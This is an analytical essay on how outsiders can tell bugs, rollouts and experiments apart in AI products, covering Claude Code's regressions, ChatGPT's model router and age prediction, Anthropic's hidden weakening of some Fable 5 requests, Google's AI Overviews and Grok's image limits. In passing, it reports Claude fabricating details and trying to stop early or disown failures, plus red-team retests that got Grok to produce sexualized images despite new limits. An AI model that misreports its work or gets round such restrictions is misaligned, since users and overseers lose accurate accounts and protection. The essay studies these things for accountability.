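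The second change was meant to save money for users who left a session idle. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic caches recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper, but drops them after a period of inactivity. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the program was supposed to delete the older reasoning once before resending the conversation to the model. By mistake, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude continued working with less and less record of its reasons. Each deletion also made the cache useless for the next request, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

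A person who worked without long breaks never encountered this bug, but a colleague who returned to the same session after lunch had it for the rest of the afternoon. Anyone checking the colleague's complaint would naturally have tried the same prompt in a new session, where the bug could not occur.

The third change was a response to the tendency of Opus 4.7, released on April 16, to write a lot. Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a wider set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and withdrew the instruction after one evaluation showed that it caused a 3% drop.

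Between April 10 and April 16, none of the three changes was in effect in an up-to-date copy of Claude Code. Someone who read the Fortune article on April 14 and then checked an up-to-date copy would have missed all three. A user who had not installed the fix could still have had the deletion bug that day. Two people could therefore run the same test on the same afternoon, with the same model and settings, and get different results because one had skipped an update.

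### Why Anthropic could not reproduce the complaints

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its employees' everyday use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Many employees were using builds for testing new features instead of the version customers had.

Two unrelated experiments also made the deletion bug harder to find. Anthropic was running a staff-only test of a new way to queue messages on its servers. It had also changed how the program displays Claude's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tried the public version. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A/B tests create the same difficulty for outsiders, who lack the engineers' means of finding out what they are running.

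Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version and to run broad evaluations of every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has also promised to release changes gradually if they might make Claude less intelligent. The next bad change should therefore harm fewer people, but it should also be harder for outsiders to confirm.

None of the three changes affected the API. Outside researchers who benchmarked Opus 4.6 through the API in March would have correctly found that the model had not degraded. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post that takes its title from Anthropic's, likewise writes that the complaints reflected real problems, but in the software around the models.

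This also weakens some of the evidence that journalists used at the time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Such small differences between models don't show that Claude Code got worse during March. Nolan also reports that the cybersecurity firm TrustedSec measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. That is a large drop, but nobody can match it to any of the three changes without knowing which tasks were tested and when.

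### What 6,852 session files showed

The most detailed outside evidence came from a user's own logs. In early April 2026, someone called "stellaraccident" complained on Claude Code's GitHub page that users could no longer trust the tool with complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account to Stella Laurenzo, who holds that position. The analysis Laurenzo posted drew on the logs of another engineer, Ben Vanik, who published it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude wrote the text using Vanik's data and tools.

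It covers 6,852 sessions between January 30 and April 1, with 234,760 tool uses, such as reading or editing a file. Claude read 6.6 files for every edit up to February 12, 2.8 from February 13 to March 7, and 2.0 from March 8 to March 23. Edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% of all edits in the first period to 34% in the last. Vanik also had to interrupt Claude far more often.

The report attributes the decline to shallower reasoning. Its summary links the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide Claude's reasoning from users, a change that reached Vanik's logs between March 5 and March 12. But the report also says the decline began in mid-February. Its figures show that the number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem. Neither those changes nor the decision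 to hide the reasoning can explain most of the fall.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, pointed to an earlier change. On February 9, with the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had made "adaptive thinking" the default, letting the model decide how long to reason. This fits the timing much better. Cherny added that hiding the reasoning affected only what the user saw, not how much Claude reasoned.

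Vanik's figures support Cherny on that last point. Each block of reasoning in the logs has a signature, and where both were visible, the signature's length closely tracked the reasoning's length (correlation 0.971). From the signatures, the report estimates that the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late in the month and 560 in the first days of March. After Anthropic hid all the reasoning, the estimated median was about 600. If the signatures remained a reliable guide, Claude reasoned at least as much after the change as just before it.

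The analysis has other weaknesses. The report emphasizes a script that Vanik wrote to catch Claude when it tried to stop early or disown a failure. The script fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But Vanik built it in response to that behavior and added each phrase after a specific incident, so it may have caught nothing earlier only because it wasn't yet in use. The baseline is also small. Judging by the report's percentages, there were about 1,200 edits in the good period and more than 14,000 in each of the next two. By early March Vanik was also running many more sessions at once, on more projects, which could account for some of the change in Claude's behavior.

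### Which suspicions were right

Users were right that Claude Code had become worse and was often reasoning less. The lower default effort set in March was one cause. Adaptive thinking was probably another, as bcherny acknowledged in a later reply to a user who had sent in five transcripts. This user's program had requested high effort every time, so the lower default did not cause the errors. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including an API version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. bcherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but another still got poor results.

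Anthropic's April postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking. The company may have ruled it out during the investigation, or seen it as a limitation of the model rather than a fault in the product. Either way, readers of the postmortem would not learn that an Anthropic engineer had found evidence of a fourth problem in the company's own data.

There is much less evidence for the suspicion that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. Vanik's report compared hours of the day and found that from March 8 the median signature length varied by a factor of 8.8 between the hour with the longest signatures and the hour with the shortest, against 2.6 before. It concludes that Anthropic had begun to adjust reasoning to the load. But the hour with the longest signatures, 1 a.m. Pacific time, contained only 13 blocks of reasoning, and the next longest only 50. Without those two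 hours, the factor is 2.6 again. Reasoning was, if anything, slightly longer during working hours than at other times.

Nolan reports that the suspicion persisted after the postmortem because Anthropic was plainly short of computing power. The company told Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, and it had capped usage at peak hours. It has also said that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is consistent with the postmortem only if "models" is read narrowly. Anthropic did not change the models, but it knowingly accepted slightly less intelligent results from Claude Code in exchange for speed and lower usage, and customers experienced the product as a whole.

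Anthropic's early replies made matters worse. According to Nolan, the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely responsible for any problems. Some users later said they felt "gaslit". An honest engineer who had tried Claude Code at work and found no problems could easily have given such a reply.

### Telling a bug from a rollout or an experiment

A bug differs from a rollout or an experiment mostly in what the company intended. An outsider who sees some accounts behave differently from others has no direct way to know which one is the cause.

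Changes in the share of users affected give some clues about the cause, but bugs can look like deliberate changes. A staged rollout should reach a growing share of users, while the share in an experiment should stay roughly constant until the company ends it. The routing error of August 2025 was unintended, but it grew from 0.8% of requests to 16%, much as a rollout would. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning affected everyone who met a certain condition, as a deliberate targeting rule would.

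Vanik's logs show how a rollout reached a single user. Anthropic hid 1.5% of the reasoning blocks on March 5, about 25% on March 7, 58% on March 8 and all of them from March 12. If Vanik had used one account, and Anthropic had assigned the change by user with immediate effect, the share would have jumped from zero to 100%. The gradual rise suggests that Anthropic assigned the change by session or request, or that sessions already running kept their old settings for some days. Such a log can reveal something about how a company assigns a change, but only if the user kept every session and started before the change.

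A release note would have been more useful than any of this investigation. Anthropic's changelog has included such a note before. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a new tool for Windows users, it announced that the tool was "progressively rolling out" and named a setting that let anyone opt in or out. A tester could switch the tool on and off on one machine and compare the results, without opening a second account.

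Cherny announced the next difference between Claude Code users less prominently, in the same Hacker News reply that defended the medium default. He wrote that Anthropic would test high effort as the default for Team and Enterprise customers. During such a test, a newsroom with a Team contract could have investigated a freelancer's complaint using a more thorough Claude than the freelancer had, unless someone there had read the reply and checked the setting.

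## ChatGPT's automatic choice of model and age group

Anthropic gave shorter plans to users chosen at random and extra planning agents to those who paid more. OpenAI has also let ChatGPT choose a version based on a message's content and its author's apparent age. Outsiders can fairly easily check a choice that depends only on the message, because they can send an exact copy, but imitating its author is much harder.

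### How the GPT-5 router worked

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, ChatGPT users got several models under one name. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), a fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model handled harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and what the user explicitly requested. Users could get the reasoning model by typing "think hard about this." Once they reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" models answered instead.

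OpenAI's *GPT‑5 system card* lists these models under separate names, such as gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. Developers could request the thinking models directly through the API, but in ChatGPT the router normally chose the model.

OpenAI kept training the router on live data, including when people switched models manually, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. The router's classification of questions as easy or hard could therefore change without a new model or a release note. OpenAI had also misjudged GPT-4o that spring partly because it relied on user preference.

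The router broke on its first day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been down for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI was also changing how the router chose models, and Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Someone who repeated a question from a bad launch-day review a day later was therefore using a repaired router with new rules.

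Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that Altman also pledged more access to reasoning. By August 12, users could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", according to OpenAI, and GPT-4o was back for paying users.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for people on the Free and Go plans, who then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they asked for reasoning themselves. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that WIRED spotted the change in the last paragraph of OpenAI's release note about GPT-5.2. In March 2026, subscribers to Plus and the more expensive plans got a setting to turn automatic switching on or off. A tester with such an account could then stop the router from changing the model between prompts.

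Usage limits could also change which model answered a user's prompts. In spring 2026, people who reached their limits got GPT-5.3 Instant Mini or GPT-5.4 mini, and paying users could not select either from the model menu. A researcher who sent hundreds of prompts from one account to average out sampling noise might have measured a smaller model than most users had.

### Emotional messages sent to another model

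On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced a different use for the router in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. The company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected.

OpenAI did not announce the day the switching began. Users found out from the technical data that accompanied ChatGPT's answers, which included the name of the model. On September 27, one user posted on X that some answers came from an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied the next day that OpenAI had "started testing" a safety routing system for "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the system worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

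Turley's description covered far more than acute distress. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) provides the best public evidence of what triggered the switch. Lex, a pseudonymous user, examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, which Lex had given a persona called Nexus. GPT-5 answered the request "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me". A question about how Nexus's views differed from the language model's also triggered the switch.

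These examples show that OpenAI was rerouting messages that showed no sign of distress, but they don't support Lex's broader conclusion that any emotional or persona-based message triggered the switch. Lex studied messages that had been rerouted and doesn't say how many emotional messages had not been. The two requests to "distil" also differed in both the praise and the name, and Lex reports only one trial of each. Sending each version several times from the same point in the conversation would have been a better test.

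Lex calls the router "previously undisclosed", which is only partly fair. OpenAI had announced the plan 26 days before Turley's statement, including that the router would override the user's choice of model. It had not disclosed the start date, the safety model's name or how readily ChatGPT would switch models. The Decoder reports that users got no notice when a switch happened, and that another model appeared to handle requests that might be illegal. Subscribers were angry about paying for a choice that OpenAI could override. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they had no way to turn the routing off.

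Asking ChatGPT which model was active was a weak substitute for a notice, because OpenAI routed each message separately. A user who asked about an odd answer might have reached a different model from the one that wrote it. For some users, a label under the reply may have been a better clue. An undated complaint on OpenAI's forum, *There’s been no official announcement, no consent*, describes the label "GPT-5" under replies to someone who had selected GPT-4o.

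On October 3, OpenAI announced that it had retrained GPT-5 Instant to respond to distress as well as the reasoning model did. Sensitive messages to Auto or to any non-reasoning model would now go to GPT-5 Instant, which was faster. The switch would have been most noticeable to people who had chosen an older model such as GPT-4o. OpenAI retired both GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026. In its note on the retirement, OpenAI did not name the model that would handle sensitive messages from then on.

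This affects research as well as complaints. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT with scenarios that included psychosis and mania. In any such test after late September 2025, some of the answers recorded for GPT-4o may have come from another model.

### Why OpenAI routes by risk

OpenAI argues that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. If so, a person in crisis should get one even if they chose another model, since few people in that state will stop to compare models. Assigning reasoning models at random would leave some people in crisis without one.

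OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. That figure describes the retrained default model and does not measure how often the router recognized a person in distress.

OpenAI could have recorded the model's name in the conversation, where a user or researcher could look it up later, without announcing each switch. There is a decent argument against announcing switches, since a banner about a safety model could feel like a rebuke to someone who has just confided in a chatbot.

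### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began introducing age prediction on January 20, 2026. The system estimates whether an account's owner is under 18 and can override the date of birth the user gave. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The estimate can change, so an account that has had the adult version for months may lose it.

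When ChatGPT judges that a user is under 18, it gives fewer answers with graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or romantic roleplay, or extreme dieting, and it shows no ads. In August 2026, OpenAI turned these protections into a separate version, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The teen version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. If a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on homework, it can steer them toward guided questions. An adult and a teenager may therefore get different answers even to the same algebra problem.

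Teenagers' accounts also differ from one another because parents can link their own account to their child's and manage some of its settings. When OpenAI introduced these controls in September 2025, parents could switch off the added content protections, but teenagers could not.

When a new estimate moves an account out of the adult version, OpenAI emails the user and shows a prompt in ChatGPT. An adult moved by mistake can correct this through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or, in Italy, possibly both. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account. Users can also look up their age category in the settings, whereas users who received HH during its A/B test could not look up which arm they were in.

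The public is much less likely to learn about teenagers whom ChatGPT treats as adults than about adults whom it treats as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system put some adults in the teen version, and those people had reason to complain. A 15-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult gets no email and may be happy with the result. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing from public complaints about how many teenagers the system misses. OpenAI admits on its help page that the prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate.

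In September 2025, OpenAI said it planned to default to the under-18 version when it was unsure of someone's age or had incomplete information. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) repeated this a month later, but the current help page does not. This matters to testers because OpenAI knows least about new accounts.

### An adult researcher posing as a teenager

Suppose a 34-year-old researcher wants to know whether ChatGPT would tell a 15-year-old how to hide an eating disorder. The researcher opens a new account and can pose as a 15-year-old in two ways.

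If the researcher enters a teenager's date of birth, OpenAI puts the account in ChatGPT for Teens. The test then shows how ChatGPT responds to teenagers who give their real age, but it leaves out those who claim to be adults.

The researcher can instead enter an adult's date of birth and write like a teenager. The version then depends on the age prediction, but most of the signals don't match a real teenager's. The account is a day old, and the researcher uses it during office hours, when a 15-year-old would often be at school. It contains test questions and none of the homework and gossip that a teenager's account collects over months.

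If ChatGPT treats the researcher's account as an adult's and gives dangerous advice, OpenAI can reasonably answer that the system would have recognized a real teenager. If ChatGPT treats the account as a teenager's, the researcher still can't conclude that the system recognizes real teenagers, because it may have responded to the writing style or to how little information it had about the account.

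A short calculation shows what is missing. Let *r* be the share of teenage users whom ChatGPT treats as adults, *a* the chance of a harmful answer in the adult version, and *t* the chance in the teen version. If each version responds to all teenagers alike, the chance that a teenager's question gets a harmful answer is

*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *t*

The researcher can estimate *a* and *t* by testing accounts in both versions and checking the age category of each. Say the results are 20% and 2%. If the system misses 5% of teenagers, teenagers overall get harmful answers 2.9% of the time. If it misses 40%, the figure is 9.2%. More test accounts would make the 20% and 2% estimates more precise, but would not help the researcher choose between 2.9% and 9.2%, because *r*, the share of teenagers the system misses, depends on how real teenagers use their accounts.

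In a randomized test, using more accounts helps because assignment doesn't depend on who the users are, so the tester's accounts are as good a sample as anyone else's. But with age prediction, a hundred new accounts used at the same hours for the same purpose could easily all get the same version, and the tester would learn little more than from one account.

Testing also changes the account, because a researcher who asks a hundred questions about self-harm adds those topics to the history from which OpenAI estimates age. Using a new account removes that history, but it also removes information that ChatGPT may need to recognize danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to detect risk that emerges over time through "subtle or evolving cues". Researchers can't test those updates by sending a single alarming message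 from an empty account. Kirgis and colleagues used 20-turn conversations, which is better, but they ran them in temporary chats on new paid accounts to keep one conversation from influencing the next. That is good experimental practice, but it makes the account even less like that of someone who has confided in ChatGPT for months.

Outsiders could estimate *r* by asking real teenagers, with their parents' consent, to look up their age category. No child would have to see a dangerous answer. With 400 randomly chosen teenage users who reported it accurately, the margin of error would be at most about five percentage points. OpenAI could run its own version and publish the result. It has begun to include tests of under-18 behavior in its system cards, covering self-harm, eating disorders and other sensitive subjects. Those tests measure how the models treat a user they are told is a teenager,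 which is closer to *t* than to *r*.

### Meta's test of its rivals

The largest known test of this kind was run for Meta, a competitor of OpenAI. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) describes a WIRED investigation of Cannes, a project the contractor Covalen managed for Meta. Hundreds of workers set up fake under-18 accounts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. They sent text and images and logged the replies in spreadsheets. One round, finished in August 2025, involved more than 45,000 prompts, and the project was still active on April 21, 2026.

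WIRED saw a spreadsheet with 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more were about eating disorders, and at least 239 were about sex or romance. In one, the worker posed as a pregnant 13-year-old who wanted to know where to buy pills. Meta called the project routine safety work. The three companies being tested had not known about the project.

These numbers, including the 45,000 prompts, show the size of the test but not how often ChatGPT or the other chatbots gave harmful answers. The August 2025 round took place before OpenAI introduced parental controls, routing of sensitive messages, or age prediction, so its results can't be used to judge any of them.

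Meta's method was well suited to finding a bad arm in a randomized test, if the workers used enough separate accounts on each chatbot. But the accounts were set up as minors' accounts, so even the later rounds, run after age prediction was introduced, would mainly have tested how ChatGPT treats teenagers who give their real age.

### Visible and hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic also uses risk to choose which model answers a request. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, automated checks flagged requests about subjects such as cyberattacks and dangerous biology. These requests went to a less powerful model, and the user saw a notice, as Fortune (2026) reports. A tester who got a weak answer could therefore tell that it had come from a different model.

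Anthropic handled requests differently if they seemed aimed at developing frontier AI models. Fable 5 still answered them, but Anthropic deliberately made it less effective without telling the user. According to the system card, quoted by Willison (2026), the methods included altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

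A few customers could have been affected much more than the low average suggests. If all the weakened requests came from 0.1% of organizations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send more requests than the average customer, which would make the share smaller. But outside evaluators who measure how well a model does AI research send this type of request. They could have published scores that were too low, with no sign in the answers that Anthropic had weakened them.

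Anthropic's reason was that it did not want to speed up the developers most willing to break its rules against using Claude to build competing models. Secrecy has some value, because a determined violator can learn from a visible block which requests to reword. But it also deceives people the check has flagged by mistake.

After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and told WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Willison quotes its announcement that it would visibly send flagged requests about AI development to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. In a later statement about a cybersecurity bypass, Anthropic also promised to notify users when it blocked a request to Fable 5 and sent it to Opus 4.8. On its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic says the checks it runs on every request are "intended to visibly fall back" to an Opus model.

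A visible fallback also makes it easier to see when a safeguard is too broad. Anthropic began with a very broad biology filter and said that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It later narrowed the filter after consulting internal and external experts. Users saw a notice each time the filter caught a question, so a biologist could count the ordinary questions it caught and report them.

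OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a system that sends suspicious requests for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected the system to affect a very small share of traffic and was still working on how to notify users.

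## Journalists' tests of Google's AI Overviews and Grok's image limits

OpenAI and Anthropic have at least outlined how they move users from one model to another. Reporters who tested Google's AI Overviews and xAI's chatbot Grok had less information and had to infer what each product was doing from its answers. The companies disputed or ignored their findings. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Grok is available in its own app and on the social network X, which, like xAI, belongs to Elon Musk.

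### Glue, rocks and faked screenshots

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the US. About a week later, people were sharing screenshots of summaries that told them to put glue on pizza or eat a rock a day. Quartz traced these answers to Reddit and satirical news sites. Google admitted on May 30 that some odd answers were real. In a blog post, *AI Overviews*, it wrote that hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that one of the few websites to discuss the question had republished satire.

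Google also said that people had shared "a very large number of faked screenshots". It said that the dangerous answers circulating about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression "never appeared" in its search results. Quartz lists a viral answer that suggested a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Google offered no search logs with its denial, so the public had only the screenshots and the company's statement to judge by.

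Google advised anyone who came across such a screenshot to repeat the search. That was good advice in the first few days, but by May 30 Google had made more than a dozen changes, including new restrictions on which searches get an overview. After that, a repeated search could fail to show the answer either because the screenshot was fake or because Google had removed a real answer.

According to the post, Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. This figure doesn't show how many people saw a bad answer, because a unique query counts once whether one person typed it or a million did. It also leaves out answers that were wrong but not harmful, obscene or otherwise against the policies.

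Before launching AI Overviews, Google tested the feature on a share of its search traffic, so some searches got a different version from others. Bucketing may also have affected the odd answers in the screenshots of late May, but no public evidence shows that the people who got them had a different version from everyone else.

### Health answers that changed and disappeared

On January 2, 2026, The Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading health advice. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* summarizes the examples. A search for the normal range of liver blood tests returned many numbers without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so people with serious liver disease could have concluded they were healthy. Another overview wrongly listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, ran exactly the same search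 more than once and got different summaries based on different sources.

According to Search Engine Journal, Google told The Guardian that many of these screenshots were "incomplete", but it did not call them fake. Google also said that, as far as it could tell, the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. A capture of the whole page would have shown whether a given overview did both.

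The Guardian's health editor, Gregory (2026), then reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that Google had removed some of the summaries. Google no longer showed one for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" or for the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* describes a check on January 13, two days after the news broke, that found no overview for either question. But slightly reworded versions could still produce one, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

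Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) reports that Google would not discuss individual removals. Removal is still by far the most likely explanation, since the overviews disappeared for the same questions The Guardian had published. It is less certain that they disappeared for everyone. If one user in ten had still been getting them, there would have been an 81% chance that two newsrooms, each checking with one browser, both missed them.

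Bucketing is only a possibility here too. The changing answers the Eve Appeal got aren't evidence of it, because a person assigned to one arm of a test normally stays there, and Google's system can write a new summary for each search.

### Four explanations for one screenshot

Suppose somebody posted a screenshot on January 14 of an overview listing liver test ranges, but a reader who typed in the question from The Guardian's article got no overview. Apart from chance, four things could explain the difference.

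| Explanation | What other people would find | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake | Nobody ever gets this summary | Pages that many people saved before any fix, none of them with the summary |
| Fixed | People got it until a certain date and not afterward | A complete page saved before that date |
| Reworded | The poster's exact words still produce it, and the reader's do not | The full text of the poster's search |
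| Another version | On the same day and with the same words, some browsers keep getting it and others never do | Repeated searches from many browsers at once |

The reader's failed search hardly helps decide between these explanations. The search would certainly fail if the screenshot was fake or if Google had removed the answer. If one user in ten still got the answer, the search would fail 90% of the time. The failure therefore lowers the odds that the reader was shown a different version, relative to the odds that the screenshot was fake, by only a tenth. A successful search would have been much more informative because it would have shown that Google's system produces such answers.

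People easily overlook the third explanation, because a small change in wording can considerably change how often an overview appears. In an academic audit of pregnancy and baby care searches, an overview appeared for 87% of questions that asked whether something was "unsafe" and 76% of the same questions when they used "safe" instead.

### An audit of 1,508 searches

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of 1,508 Google searches run on April 8 and 9, 2025. The researchers sampled real questions from a public collection of Bing searches by topic and type, such as "how to" or "when". They also selected 157 yes-or-no questions and wrote each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version.

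AI Overviews appeared for 84% of the searches. For 322 searches, Google also showed a featured snippet, an older feature that quotes a single web page. The researchers compared the two answers by hand and found them inconsistent in about a third of cases. Most conflicts concerned numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts, or conditions and degrees of risk. Direct contradictions made up 1.8% of the pairs. According to one overview, feta cheese can be unsafe during pregnancy, but the snippet below it listed feta among the safe dairy foods. Only 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets suggested consulting a health professional.

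To control variation, the researchers searched from one internet address in New York using an automated Chrome browser. They did not log in, which kept account history out of the results. They saved every page's code and extracted the answers afterward, so other researchers can check what Google returned.

In September 2024, they had also tested the effect of location by running 528 other searches as if from five US cities. They gave the browser precise coordinates because they had found that proxy servers and VPNs, which route a connection through another place, may not accurately change the location Google uses. Overviews appeared in 91% to 93% of results in every city, and in a sample of 100 searches, their content did not differ significantly between cities. Because Google often rephrases an overview even for an identical search, they had people judge whether two versions agreed instead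 of matching the text word for word.

The audit did not test for bucketing. All 1,508 searches may have fallen in a single test arm, since Hu and colleagues do not say whether the browser started each one without cookies. They acknowledge that their results describe one point in time. But bucketing can't explain the contradictions, because both answers appeared on the same page for the same user. At most, the share of contradictory pages might differ in another arm.

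They also found 157 overviews that Google had generated and sent to the browser but kept off the screen. About 16% of these hidden overviews had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of visible ones, and the hidden ones often included anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content. So Google can generate a bad answer that users never see. If it did the same in 2024, its statement that certain answers "never appeared" could be true even if its system had written them. A researcher who collects only page code can also mistake a hidden answer for one that users saw.

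### Limits by subscription, country and app

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photos of real people, and many used it to undress women and children. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported on January 2 that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing and that the French government had called its output "clearly illegal". By January 6, governments around the world were objecting (Chan, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, 2026). Suzanne Vergnolle, who has studied the case under EU law, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

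X responded with a series of limits, and none of them covered every user in every product.

| Date in 2026 | Limit | Where it applied | Who it affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 9 | No creating or editing images without a paid subscription | Grok on X | Most users, who had no subscription |
| January 14 | No editing of real people into revealing clothing | The Grok account on X | Everyone, including subscribers |
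| January 14 | No images of people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | Grok and X | Users in places where such images are illegal |

Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the standalone Grok app still let people create pictures for free after the first limit. On January 10, someone without a subscription could have found the feature blocked on X but available in the app on the same phone. This documented difference followed a rule rather than random assignment.

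Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) quotes the January 14 statement. X did not name the countries where it would block such images. News reports differed on what X had promised. Cyber Daily's *X claims fix of Grok nudity generation* (2026) said the whole fix applied only where such images were illegal, although the second limit had no such condition.

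Reports that the fix had failed appeared almost immediately. On January 15, The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that people could still edit images in this way, and TechSpot mentioned reports that the restriction was easy to bypass. A gradual release could plausibly explain failures on the first day, since a change may take hours or days to reach every server and app, but that explanation becomes less plausible with each week that failures continue.

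### Nine reporters and 98 prompts

Reuters ran the most careful retest and published it on February 3, 2026, as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. The Independent's longer version, *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, gives the details. Six men and three women in the US and the UK gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and invented stories in which the person in the photo had not consented.

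In the first round, from January 14 to 16, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In the second round, on January 27 and 28, Grok produced sexualized images for 29 of 43 prompts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama did not produce any images for the same or nearly the same prompts.

The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, and Reuters rightly said it could not tell whether the cause was a change in the model, a change in policy or randomness. If Grok had not changed and every prompt were independent, a difference this large would still arise by chance more than one time in ten. Some prompts were follow-ups in the same conversation, which makes chance an even more plausible explanation.

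Of the 24 prompts that didn't work, only seven produced a message calling the request inappropriate. In the other cases Grok gave no response, showed a generic error or drew a different, apparently invented person. A tester who counted all 24 as refusals would have overstated how often Grok refused.

The failure was also too common to have been limited to a small test group. Reuters does not say how many prompts each reporter sent, but if the nine reporters split the first 55 about equally, at six or seven each, any seven of them sent at most 43. The 45 successes must then have come from at least eight reporters. If only half of all accounts had the faulty version, the chance that eight or more of the nine reporters had it would be about 2%. Bucketing could still explain some of the differences between attempts, but there is no evidence that it does.

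Which app a tester uses, and in which country, matters more. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing images in such large numbers, but the chatbot still produced them when asked. X's limit for all users had named only "the Grok account", so the company could have literally kept that promise while the chatbot continued to produce the images.

The limit by country is harder to assess. A London reporter got Grok to produce bikini images of a colleague who, according to the prompt, did not consent. A lawyer told Reuters that creating nonconsensual sexualized images in Britain can lead to prosecution. If X counted the UK among the places where such images are illegal, its block either failed or had not yet taken effect. The Reuters report doesn't date the London test or break down the results by country or subscription, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

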